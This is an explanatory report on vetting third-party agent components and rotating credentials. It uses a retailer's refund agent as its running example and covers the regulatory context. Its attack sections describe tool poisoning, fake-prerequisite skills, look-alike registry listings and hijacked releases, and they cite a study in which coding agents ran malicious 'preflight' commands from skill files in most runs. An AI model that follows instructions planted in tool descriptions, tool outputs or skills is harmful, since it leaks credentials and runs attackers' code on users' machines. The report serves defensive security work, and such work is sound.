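# Validating third-party components and rotating credentials in AI agent systems

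## Agents, their third-party components and their credentials

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a database query or a request to a payment service. Organisations seldom write every tool themselves, so they install third-party components, which are programs, packages and bundles of instructions that give an agent new abilities. The agent also needs credentials, the keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of permission. Installing a component therefore brings code and text written by outsiders into a system that uses the organisation's credentials.

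Vetting and rotation limit the danger. Vetting means checking a component before installation and again whenever it changes. Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one so that the old one stops working. Software teams were reviewing the packages they depend on, and administrators were changing passwords, long before language models existed. Agents have made both practices more pressing, partly because so many components now exist for them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the developer kits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools, a fourfold rise within the year. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, counted 170,226 skills, one type of component, on a single marketplace in February 2026.

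### One refund, step by step

In one example, a retailer's support agent reads customers' tickets through a third-party Model Context Protocol (MCP) server and issues refunds through a payment service. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through MCP, and a tool is a single named function, such as fetching a ticket. The host is the application that runs the model. According to the Model Context Protocol overview, the host creates one client, or connector, for each server it uses. The retailer's ticket server is local, meaning it runs on the same machine as the agent. The payment company's server is remote. It runs on the payment company's computers, and the agent reaches it over the web.

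To install the ticket server, an employee first finds it in a registry, a catalogue of components, and adds it to the host's configuration. The entry for the remote payment server is little more than a web address, while the entry for the local ticket server is a command that the host runs to start the server as a program on the retailer's machine. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires any client with a one-click installer to show that command in full, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for the user's approval. A related Model Context Protocol proposal explains that one-click installers could run embedded commands that the user never saw. However, reading the command doesn't tell the employee what the program does once it is running.

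Before the agent can use the ticket server, the client asks it for a list of its tools. The server returns definitions like this one:

```json
{
  "name": "get_ticket",
  "description": "Return the text and status of a support ticket.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "ticket_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["ticket_id"]
  }
}
```

The host combines the definitions from all connected servers into one list and adds it to the model's context, the text the model processes before producing each response. The model chooses tools based on these definitions, without access to the server's code. Because the server's author writes the description, the context now contains text from an outsider alongside the retailer's own instructions.

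Suppose a customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived broken. The model requests `get_ticket` with the ticket's number. The client passes the request to the ticket server, which queries the retailer's help-desk system and returns the ticket, and its text is also added to the context. The model then requests a second tool, `issue_refund`, from the payment company's server, with an order number and an amount. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them based on its own interpretation of the situation. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call, so a refund can go through without anyone at the retailer reviewing it.

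The credentials travel separately from this text. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorization rules, a local server should take its credentials from the environment, the set of named values that a program receives when it starts. The ticket server gets its help-desk key this way. For the remote payment server, the client puts an access token in the header of every web request. The model supplies the order number and the amount and doesn't need to see either credential. The payment server must reject tokens issued for other services. Authorization is optional in MCP, however, and some servers have none.

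### Skills, plugins and registries

An MCP server gives an agent new functions, while a skill gives it a procedure. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and written instructions. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. The retailer might install a skill on refund policy, with instructions to check the delivery date, ask for a photograph and refund in full below £50. At startup, the agent loads the name and description of each installed skill, which take up about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. It loads the full instructions only when a task seems to need them. An experimental field lists pre-approved tools that the skill may use, so a skill's author can propose some of the skill's permissions.

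An agent can run a script that its model has not read. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* gives the example of a skill for PDF forms with a Python script that the agent can run without loading the script into its context, which saves space. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit the files in skills from any other source.

A plugin is an installable package that may contain skills, MCP server settings, commands (ready-made prompts that a user invokes) and hooks (instructions that the host runs automatically at set moments). The software company Red Hat said in August 2026 that in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a session-start hook runs in every session before the user types anything. It also said that a script in a plugin runs with the user's full permissions and without going through the model.

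Each agent product used to have its own plugin layout. Plugin authors had to maintain a separate manifest for each product they wanted to reach, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). On 6 August 2026, maintainers from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published a common format, Agent Plugins 1.0.0, and Google joined them, according to Hou, Wang and Blount's *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (2026). Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins 1.0.0* lists ChatGPT and Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code as supporting it at launch.

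Under the Agent Plugins specification, a plugin is a folder containing a plugin.json file that identifies the plugin. The folder can also contain a skills folder and an mcp.json file, which lists MCP servers. Version 1 standardises only skills and MCP servers because hooks and commands still differ too much between products. The retailer could install its ticket server and refund skill together as one plugin.

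The specification bars plugins from carrying secrets in their environment settings or web headers, because anyone with the package can read them. It also requires paths to a plugin's own files to stay inside the plugin's folder, but warns that this does not sandbox the program the plugin starts. The client may give that program all of the host's environment variables or remove some first. A companion Agent Plugins guide also leaves permission prompts, trust policy and sandboxing to each client. API Evangelist, a site about software interfaces, noted that version 1.0.0 has no signature checks and no registry. The standard format makes a plugin easier to inspect and to move between products, but using it does not show that the plugin is safe.

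A registry can be public or internal to one organisation. It runs nothing on the host but determines which files arrive there. Some registries also check what they list. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes how ClawHub, the public registry of the OpenClaw project, combines the results of three scanners into a verdict on each skill.

| Component | Where its code runs | Text it places in the model's context |
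|---|---|---|
| Tool | Inside the server that offers it | Its definition and its results |
| Local MCP server | On the host machine, usually with the user's permissions | Definitions and results of all its tools |
| Remote MCP server | On its operator's machines, without direct access to the host's files | Definitions and results of all its tools |
| Skill | On the host machine, if it has scripts and the agent runs them | A description at startup, full instructions on use |
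| Plugin | On the host machine, for hooks, scripts and local servers | Whatever its skills and servers contribute |
| Registry | Not on the host | None, unless the agent searches the catalogue |

### What a component inherits

Chen and colleagues take the term *ambient authority* from research on computer permissions. It means that an installed skill inherits all the privileges of the process that runs it, and nobody authorises its use of each credential separately. The skill can read environment variables and the files where developers keep cloud keys, and use the machine's network connection. A local MCP server normally inherits privileges in the same way. *Security Best Practices* recommends, but does not require, that clients run such servers in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network.

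The retailer's ticket server is for reading tickets, so it needs only the help desk key. If the payment token is in a file that the server's user account can open, the server can open it too. It then has access to refunds, although nobody decided during installation that it should.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar hypothetical case. A company adds a third-party scheduling component to an agent that sorts support tickets. It does not review privileges thoroughly, and it grants broad access at startup. An attacker then takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on stored permission decisions instead of checking each request, and poor separation between systems lets the attacker move to neighbouring agents that handle billing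 and refunds.

Ordinary software libraries also have ambient authority. A library runs with the permissions of the program that loads it, and a malicious one can steal keys in much the same way. But a programmer decides in advance which of a library's functions to call, and the library's documentation has no effect on the running program. An agent's model makes that decision during the task, based partly on text that the component's author wrote. Koc and colleagues describe a skill as part of the agent's "effective program" once it is installed. Much of that program is prose. About 10% of the 67,453 ClawHub skills in their May 2026 snapshot included code files, so a scanner that looks only for malicious code has little to examine in the rest.

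Hostile text can also do damage without stealing anything. A sentence in the ticket server's description, or in a ticket it returns, might lead the agent to refund an order that the customer never sent back. The payment token would not leak, and the payment company would receive a valid request. Remote servers can also do this, although they cannot open the host's files. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools can send arbitrary instructions back to the model, and that agents more often select tools with persuasive descriptions. Red Hat concludes that reviewers should read a skill file as carefully as code with full permissions.

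### How long a credential works

The simplest credential is a static key, a string of characters that stays valid until someone replaces or cancels it. A static key for a payment service is usually also a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it, whether that is the retailer's agent or a thief with a copy.

MCP bases authorization for remote servers on OAuth, a family of standards. An employee signs in at an authorization server, which issues tokens, and approves the agent's access. The client then receives an access token, which it sends with every request. It may also receive a refresh token, which it sends only to the authorization server to get the next access token. Access tokens can therefore expire quickly without the employee having to sign in again. They are still bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it until it expires. A stolen refresh token is more dangerous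 because it may let a thief keep getting new access tokens long after the first one has expired. MCP therefore requires clients to keep refresh tokens confidential in storage and in transit.

A credential's lifetime is the time from its issue to its automatic expiry. Suppose the payment service issues an access token at 9:00 with a lifetime of one hour, and a thief copies it at 9:20. The exposure window, the time during which the stolen copy still works, is 40 minutes. Revocation, the cancelling of a credential before its expiry, can shorten the window if somebody notices the theft and the payment service stops accepting the token. A stolen static key works until a person acts. Regular rotation limits the window even if nobody notices the theft. If the retailer replaces the key every Monday, a copy stolen on Friday works for about three days. The retailer must also invalidate the old key,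 because issuing a new one does not disable the thief's copy.

The damage from a stolen credential depends on how long a thief can use it and on its scope, the set of actions it permits. A thief can do less with a token that only issues small refunds than with one that opens the whole payment account. *Security Best Practices* adds that revoking an all-purpose token disrupts every task that depends on it, which may well make an organisation hesitate when it should act quickly.

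### Why vetting and rotation belong together

Vetting lowers the chance that the retailer installs a hostile ticket server, and rotation limits how long stolen access lasts if it does. Each control is weak without the other. If a retailer vets carefully but keeps one static payment key for years, a single hostile component that it misses can steal the key, and the thief can wait for a convenient moment to use it. The Australian Signals Directorate lists static keys and keys shared between agents among the conditions that let attackers steal an agent's identity. A retailer that replaces its tokens every hour but installs components without vetting them can end up with a hostile server on its machine that reads each new token as it arrives. Rotation then does little good until someone finds and removes the server.

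## How malicious components reach agents

An attacker who wants to run code on the retailer's machine can publish a component in disguise or tamper with one that people already trust. The attacker can also write text that misleads the agent's model, without changing any code. Some components written in good faith also contain programming mistakes that let attackers in.

| Route | What the attacker controls | What the victim sees | What the attacker can take |
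|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike name | A whole component and its listing | A familiar name or a popular project | Anything the component's process can open |
| Fake prerequisite | The component's instructions | A routine setup step | Anything the extra program can open |
| Tool poisoning | Text in a tool's description or output | A tool that works normally | Whatever the agent's other tools can reach |
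| Release takeover | A publishing account, pipeline or store | A new version from the usual publisher | Anything the real component can open |
| Exploitable flaw | Input to an honest component | The component they meant to install | Whatever the flaw exposes |

### Look-alike names and faked popularity

If the retailer's employee misspells the ticket server's name when searching a registry, and an attacker has registered that misspelling, the employee finds a listing, instructions and a program that all come from the attacker. The security firm Koi (2026) audited every skill on ClawHub and found 29 with names like "clawhubb" and "cllawhub", close to the name of the registry's own command-line tool. According to *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the security firm Antiy, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could upload a skill.

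Zenity Labs found that attackers had also cloned existing skills and added credential-stealing code only later, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* in August 2026. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, but that figure doesn't measure how many people ran the harmful code, and attackers can inflate it.

Attackers can also fake other signs of popularity. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes an operation that the application-security firm Apiiro reported. The attackers published MCP servers that posed as tools for two cryptocurrency exchanges, Lighter and Aster. Apiiro tried 54 searches that a developer might run on GitHub, and one of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of them. Of 1,319 accounts that starred, copied or posted on the repositories, 1,222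 looked like fakes created in batches. A bot wrote 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded code changes, which made the projects look active.

To become a victim, a user only had to copy one of these servers from GitHub and configure an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline to start it. In Apiiro's isolated test on Windows, the server fetched an encrypted payload about 18 seconds after it started, and the malware was running before the agent's first tool call, so approval prompts for tool calls would have come too late. Scanners that check packages in registries would also have missed this code, because it came straight from a repository.

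The payload contained a program that steals data and another that replaces a copied cryptocurrency address with one of the attackers' own. Those addresses had received about $49,900 at mid-November prices, though not all of that is confirmed as losses. Apiiro did not publish the number of victims.

### Fake prerequisites

Koi disclosed on 1 February 2026 that its audit of the 2,857 skills on ClawHub had found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills posed as wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers and similar tools, and came with instructions to install another program first. Antiy found accompanying documents of 500 to 700 lines, probably written with AI, with the harmful link under the heading "Prerequisites" or "Setup".

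On Windows, the link led to a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners cannot open. On a Mac, the instructions told the user to paste a command into the terminal that downloaded Atomic Stealer. Criminals rent this program for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, chat sessions, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The malware was not in the skill itself, so a scan of the skill's files would have found little more than text and a link.

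An agent may also carry out the setup step itself. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, describes skills that instruct the agent to install untrusted software. According to *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026), in June 2026 CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for European Union institutions, described a "DeepSeek-Claw" skill that tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps. If the agent can run commands without approval, its user may never see these steps.

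Of the six malicious skills that Koi found outside the main campaign, three also included an instruction to install a fake extra program. Two others had a backdoor, about 180 lines into working search code, that opened whenever someone used the search. The last was a supposed weather assistant that sent the agent's settings file, which holds credentials, to an outside address. The backdoors and the weather assistant worked without anyone having to follow a suspicious instruction.

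### Why the ClawHub counts differ

| Source | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills or packages | Number examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 1 February | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Antiy | 5 February | 1,184 | Historical repository | Not comparable |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 5 February | 76 | 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Koi, update | 16 February | 824 | More than 10,700 | Under 8% |

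ClawHub's rapid growth explains much of the difference between Koi's two totals, but not why Antiy had already counted more malicious packages on 5 February than Koi reported on 16 February. Antiy searched the registry's historical repository, so its total includes packages that ClawHub had already removed. Two accounts had uploaded 1,067 (90%) of the 1,184 packages Antiy counted, so the total reflects how fast a few people could upload more than how many attackers there were.

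Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also searched a historical copy of ClawHub, but they counted only the malicious skills that a person had confirmed, 76 in all. This is a minimum because they did not have time to review every flagged skill. They counted multiple versions of a skill once but counted copies under a new name or author separately. Their scanners found at least one critical issue in 534 skills, or 13.4%. This is close to Koi's 11.9%, but it is based on suspicious patterns, and the team had not confirmed that all 534 were malicious.

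Other counts vary just as widely. *ClawdPwned*, a separate research audit, identified 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, cites an estimate by the security company Bitdefender that about 17% of the skills it analysed from OpenClaw's first few weeks were malicious. Ou and colleagues repeat Cisco's figure of more than 800 skills planted by ClawHavoc, roughly 20% of the registry. Koi's 824 skills came from a registry of more than 10,700, so the 20% is presumably based on a smaller total.

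Ou and colleagues report that, across public registries more broadly, Liu and colleagues confirmed malicious behaviour in only 157 of 98,380 skills (0.16%). A low share can still matter when each upload can reach many people. Antiy found that 60 malicious packages from one account were still available and had 14,285 downloads in total. However, the Snyk team's scanners found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, another marketplace. None of these counts measures how likely a typical user is to install a malicious skill, because people do not choose skills at random.

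### How often agents follow a malicious skill

In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens once a malicious skill is in place. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose engineers get skills from public marketplaces, open-source repositories and one another. The researchers say skills from these sources rarely go through the checks that companies apply to ordinary code.

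The team took 471 attack commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library of security tests. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command, which produced 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a compulsory "preflight" step, like the setup developers often run before building software. The team then asked two coding agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, to build a simple web app in a folder containing one of the files. The agents had up to 120 seconds, and all their actions were automatically approved.

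The researchers counted an attack as successful if the log showed that the agent had run the command or had stated that it would, whether or not the command achieved its harmful purpose. Three small language models judged each log by majority vote and had to quote evidence from it. The attacks succeeded in 95.5–96.1% of Gemini CLI's completed runs and 71.6–74.0% of Qwen Code's. The lower figure in each range is based on the judges' vote, and the higher one also includes runs with clear statements of intent that the judges missed.

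The result for Qwen Code is less certain than its narrow range suggests. The three judges agreed about its runs no more often than they would have by chance, and a single judge could have misstated the rate by more than 20 percentage points. However, the final labels agreed well with those of human reviewers who had not seen the automated verdicts.

The agents seldom recognised a threat, and explicitly refused on safety grounds in 1.99% of the 5,629 completed runs. When an attack failed, it was usually because the agent overlooked the preflight step or mentioned it without committing to run it. Qwen Code sometimes declined the step as irrelevant to the task, which Gemini CLI never did. The agents differed most on commands that send data out, where the attack succeeded in 95.5% of Gemini CLI's runs and 38.5% of Qwen Code's. Which model had written the description made almost no difference.

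Yang and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound because they tried only one simple disguise. However, other parts of the set-up favoured the attacker, because the agents needed no approval and their instructions were to review the available skills and carry out the necessary steps without asking. The study also covers only one task and two agents. It is good evidence that these agents, left unsupervised, will often accept a harmful command as routine setup, but it does not give a success rate for attacks on agents in general.

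### Tool poisoning

In tool poisoning, the attacker hides instructions to the agent in a tool's description or output. For example, the author of the ticket server could add a sentence to the description of `get_ticket` instructing the model to copy a customer's payment history into every ticket request. The tool would still fetch tickets correctly, so the retailer's employee would see nothing wrong. The model receives the extra sentence even if it never calls the tool.

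According to *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), the protocol does not validate this text and most monitoring systems do not display it. The descriptions of a tool's individual inputs can also carry hidden instructions.

There is less public evidence of poisoned descriptions than of fake prerequisites. Shen and colleagues point to community reports from the MCP registries Smithery and Glama, and to attacks that researchers staged. They give more detail about a case from early 2025 in which the malicious text came from a tool's output. Attackers placed malicious files in public GitHub repositories. The developer had not installed anything malicious, but when their agent read one of these files through a GitHub tool, the text led it to use a second tool to send out data from private repositories.

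Many ordinary skills expose agents to the same danger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetched content from third parties, such as web pages or forum posts. All 76 skills the Snyk team confirmed as malicious contained malicious code patterns, and 91% also contained text meant to manipulate the model. Such text can persuade an agent to accept code that a person would reject.

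### Takeover of a trusted release

Checking a publisher's name does not help if an attacker can publish under it. On 23 September 2026, malicious versions of two MemTensor packages appeared on npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python code. Both packages belonged to MemOS, an agent memory framework with about 11,500 GitHub stars. *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the attacker used a maintainer's GitHub account to add malicious code directly to the project. *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (ClawBeat, 2026), an AI-generated news summary, adds that the attacker obtained publishing tokens through the project's automated release pipeline.

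Users saw new versions of a package they already had. On npm, the attacker placed three malicious versions between normal ones, possibly to test improvements to the payload. The code ran when the OpenClaw agent started and each time the agent recalled something from memory, not during installation, when many security tools check for malicious code. On each recall, the agent also passed the user's current prompt to the malware, so any secret in the prompt could leak too.

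Zanki's analysis for the security firm Socket, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (2026), published the same day, found that both packages installed programs that send out developers' secrets. According to 林, the malware searched for 13 categories of credential, including cloud keys, payment keys and the tokens that developers use to publish packages. It also contained functions for publishing infected packages itself, although nobody had observed it spreading further. In October, an attacker compromised Tensorlake's npm package with a worm that steals credentials and can republish packages (The Hacker News, *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm*, 2026).

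Attackers can also tamper with the store that delivers a component, without compromising its publisher. On 29 October 2026, an attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the extension marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, an outside supplier of AI training and inference. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy records of past agent sessions. A few of those records contained credentials that gave the attacker access to some of the online services Cursor used. Another stolen credential then let the attacker write to the marketplace's cache, which holds the copies that users download.

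OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that the altered extension matched the normal version except for one file, where 66 lines of malicious code ran before the real program. Writing for the security firm Phorion, Hall noted in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (2026) that an extension runs with the permissions of the editor and its user. OpenSourceMalware initially identified the source as Open VSX, the registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace, but Cursor's later investigation found that Open VSX had never held the malware. Checking Anthropic's official release or Open VSX would therefore have revealed nothing wrong.

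The altered copies were available for about 11 hours, and Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users may have received them. Cursor's *Security notice* says the extension collected details such as user names, email addresses and the names of environment variables. The extension also tried to give the attacker lasting remote login access, but errors in the malicious code and a lack of administrator rights prevented this on most machines.

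### Honest components with exploitable flaws

A component can be dangerous even if its author is honest and its release is genuine. Shen and colleagues describe a critical flaw in mcp-remote, a package that connects agents to remote MCP servers. During sign-in setup, a malicious server could send the package a specially constructed web address that made it run commands on the user's machine. The flaw affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments. An attacker only had to persuade someone to connect the unaltered package to a hostile server.

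An organisation should remove a malicious component and treat every credential it could access as stolen. A flawed component may need only an update, unless there are signs that someone has exploited it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same distinction in their scan of the skills.sh top 100. They found no malicious behaviour, but up to 9% of the skills had a weakness, such as careless handling of credentials or use of untrusted web content.

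Some risks come from a component's design. The Snyk team describes a skill for Moltbook, a service with 1.5 million users, that regularly checks the service's website for new instructions. The website's operator, or anyone who took over the site, could send malicious instructions to every agent that runs the skill.

### What attackers do with credentials

Many of these attackers wanted credentials. Antiy concludes that the ClawHavoc attackers sought money and mainly targeted cryptocurrency wallets and developers' credentials, including cloud and SSH keys. An agent's machine is a convenient place to find them because the agent needs access to many services.

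Stolen credentials can also help an attacker reach more victims. An attacker with a stolen publishing token can release a harmful version of a legitimate package, whose users may have publishing tokens of their own. In the Cursor case, one exposed key led to more credentials and eventually to a marketplace serving thousands of users.

Some attackers had goals other than stealing credentials. The fake MCP servers diverted cryptocurrency payments directly, and the Snyk team found skills that seemed intended only to cause damage. The altered Claude Code extension did not collect the values of environment variables, which often contain keys. Cursor still told affected users to replace every credential accessible from their machines, because an attacker with a working backdoor could have collected them later.

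## Deciding which components to allow

In many of the attacks described so far, someone installed a component after seeing little more than its name and description. In an approval process, a reviewer gathers facts about the component before it is installed, compares them with its intended task, and records a decision before any agent may load it. The official guidance doesn't prescribe one procedure, but the retailer could combine its recommendations into a sequence for reviewing its ticket server.

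### From request to decision

An employee first submits a request that names the component, its exact version and its purpose. The purpose should be specific enough for a reviewer to test, such as "The support agent needs to read customers' tickets." "Help-desk integration" is too vague because it could justify almost any permission.

The request also names an owner, someone at the retailer who is responsible for the component while it is in use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to include only components that "the owner fully understands and accepts the risks of". The owner also has to act when the publisher announces a flaw, and have the component removed when the support team no longer needs it.

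Next, the reviewer checks the component's origin and publisher. Following the link to the server from the help-desk company's own website is safer than using a search result. The reviewer then confirms that the account publishing the package belongs to that company. Stars and download counts are weak evidence because attackers fake both.

The reviewer also needs a list of the server's dependencies, which are the other packages it loads. A short program can depend on dozens of packages written by people the retailer has never heard of, and each package runs with the server's permissions.

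The reviewer then compares the server's permissions with its stated purpose. To read tickets, the server needs a network connection to the help desk and a key with read access to it. Anything more requires an explanation. The reviewer also has to check what the server inherits from the user account that runs it, such as access to the file with the payment token.

Tickets contain names, addresses and complaints, so the reviewer asks where the ticket text goes. It might go only to the help-desk system and the company that runs the model, or also to the component's author in error reports. The operator of a remote server receives whatever the agent sends to that server. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), in separate guidance on AI supply chains, advises organisations to examine a vendor's data handling as well as its security, and to put security requirements into the contract.

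These answers determine the component's risk tier, which sets how closely it is inspected and who may approve it. The approver can refuse the component, approve it or approve it with conditions. An approval covers one version for one purpose and has an expiry date, after which the owner must justify the component again.

A hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows why approvals should expire. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents gradually start to rely on it. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's excessive privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. A later review could have caught the excess access. The case also shows that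 a tool's tier should depend on the access of the agent that uses it, because this tool seemed harmless on its own.

### A refusal and an approval with conditions

Suppose the employee finds two servers that can read tickets. The reviewer's notes might look like this:

| Step | Server from a search result | Server from the help-desk company |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Three-week-old account with a name close to the company's | Account linked from the company's website |
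| Dependencies | No list, and setup requires a separate program | List supplied, with four direct dependencies |
| Permissions | All environment variables | A key that can read, edit and delete tickets |
| Data destinations | Help desk and an unexplained second address | Help desk only |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve with conditions, for six months |

The first server sends customers' data to an unexplained address, which is reason enough to refuse it, even though some of its other warning signs could be innocent. For example, a hobbyist may publish a good program from a new account. The reviewer also doesn't need this server, because another supplier offers the same function.

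The second server has a trustworthy publisher, but it includes tools for editing and deleting tickets, which the support agent doesn't need. The reviewer approves it on condition that the retailer issues a read-only key, turns off the extra tools, and runs the server under a separate user account that cannot read the payment token. The server may connect only to the help desk.

These conditions still help if the reviewer has misjudged the publisher. A hostile version of the server could read tickets, but it could not delete them or steal the payment token. It could still return text that misleads the agent into issuing a refund through the payment server, so the retailer might require a person to confirm refunds above a set amount. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when such confirmation is necessary.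 The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which a cautious reader could take to rule out all automatic refunds.

### What official guidance recommends

The agencies' *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the most direct official advice on the subject. They released it on 1 May 2026, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. People often call it the Five Eyes guidance, after the intelligence alliance of the five countries involved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is a co-author.

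*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, is a European standard for AI systems in general, published by the standards organisation ETSI. The industry group techUK explains in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the standard builds on earlier guidelines from the NCSC and its US counterpart, CISA, and on a UK government code of practice. The two documents therefore share some of their origins, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

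| Question | Five Eyes guidance | ETSI EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Where may components come from? | Trusted sources, with a trusted registry of components | Any source, after a risk assessment and due diligence |
| What may an agent use? | An allow list of tools and versions, verified regularly | No allow list, but an inventory of assets and their connections |
| What access may it have? | The minimum for its task | Only what its function requires, after a risk assessment |
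| What if documentation is poor? | No specific rule | A written justification, a risk assessment and mitigating controls |

An allow list names what agents may use and excludes everything else. It is stricter than an inventory, which records what an organisation has without forbidding additions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners include versions in the list, so approving version 2.1 of the ticket server would not cover version 2.2. They do not say who should run the "trusted registry". The law firm Reed Smith interprets the advice as a list that each organisation keeps for itself, and tells clients not to use anything outside it.

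The agencies also recommend writing tool descriptions in a consistent format, without persuasive language, and keeping logs of tool use that people can read. But they do not define a trusted source or suggest how often to verify a tool, so two organisations could follow the same advice and reach opposite decisions about the same component.

ETSI requires more paperwork. A company that deploys a poorly documented component must be able to justify the choice in writing, for example by showing that no other supplier exists, and must share the explanation with the system's users in an accessible form. The justification would fail for the refused ticket server, because the help-desk company offers an alternative. The trade publication AI News calls the supply-chain rules an immediate "friction point" for companies that rely on outside vendors or open-source repositories.

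The Five Eyes agencies refer readers to OWASP for threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system. OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, and the agencies' further reading includes its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. A list of risks can help the retailer's reviewer decide which questions to ask, but the reviewer still has to get the answers from the component and its publisher. The agencies caution that OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications concentrates on weaknesses in models and may miss attacks specific to agents.

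### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the packages inside a program, usually with their names, versions and suppliers. A reviewer can check the list against databases of known flaws before approving a component. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer buyers of agent systems to CISA's guidance on SBOMs.

An SBOM is also useful after approval. When the malicious MemTensor packages appeared in September 2026, a company with SBOMs for all its agents could have searched those SBOMs for the package names and affected versions instead of inspecting each machine or asking each team.

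However, an SBOM doesn't show whether the contents it lists are safe. Checking the list against a database of known flaws would miss a new malicious package, because it has no entry there. Some SBOMs cover only direct dependencies, so a harmful package two levels down may not appear. Many skills consist only of prose, so an SBOM would list almost nothing for them. Customers of a remote server must also trust the operator's SBOM, because the software runs on the operator's machines.

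### What the law requires

The Five Eyes guidance is advice, and conforming to EN 304 223 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The standard uses "shall" throughout to mark what an organisation must do to conform. Estonia's standards body lists no directive or regulation behind the standard in its catalogue (EVS, 2025).

The Cyber Resilience Act is a binding European Union regulation on the security of hardware and software products. Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they build third-party components into a product, so that those components do not compromise its security. This duty also covers free and open-source components that nobody sells. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must also report it to the component's maintainer and deal with it in the product.

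The Act's introductory recitals explain that the right amount of due diligence depends on the component's risk. They list four possible actions:

- check that the component's maker has shown that it complies with the Act, for example through the CE mark
- check that the component gets regular security updates
- check that public databases list no known vulnerabilities in it
- carry out additional security tests

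The first three checks work best on benign components with a history. A newly published malicious skill might pass the database check because nobody has reported it yet, and an attacker who takes over a well-maintained package inherits its good update record. Of the four checks, only security tests directly examine what the component does.

Manufacturers must also draw up an SBOM that covers at least a product's top-level dependencies. They may choose whether to give it to users, so a retailer that wants one from a supplier should ask for it in the contract.

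Most of the Act, including the due diligence and SBOM duties, applies from 11 December 2027. The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on the market before December 2027. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or of a severe security incident affecting it, must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Severe incidents under the Act include those that could introduce malicious code into a user's systems, so a hijacked release of a commercial component seems to qualify. The reporting platform was still unavailable eight days before the reporting duties began, according to *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), an article for the security firm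 Compass Security.

The due diligence duty falls on manufacturers that place products on the market. The open-source organisation OSADL (2026) explains that the Act's obligations apply primarily to those products, not to the components inside them. A retailer that only runs an agent for its own support desk would probably have no such duty. The help-desk company probably would if it sells software that includes the ticket server.

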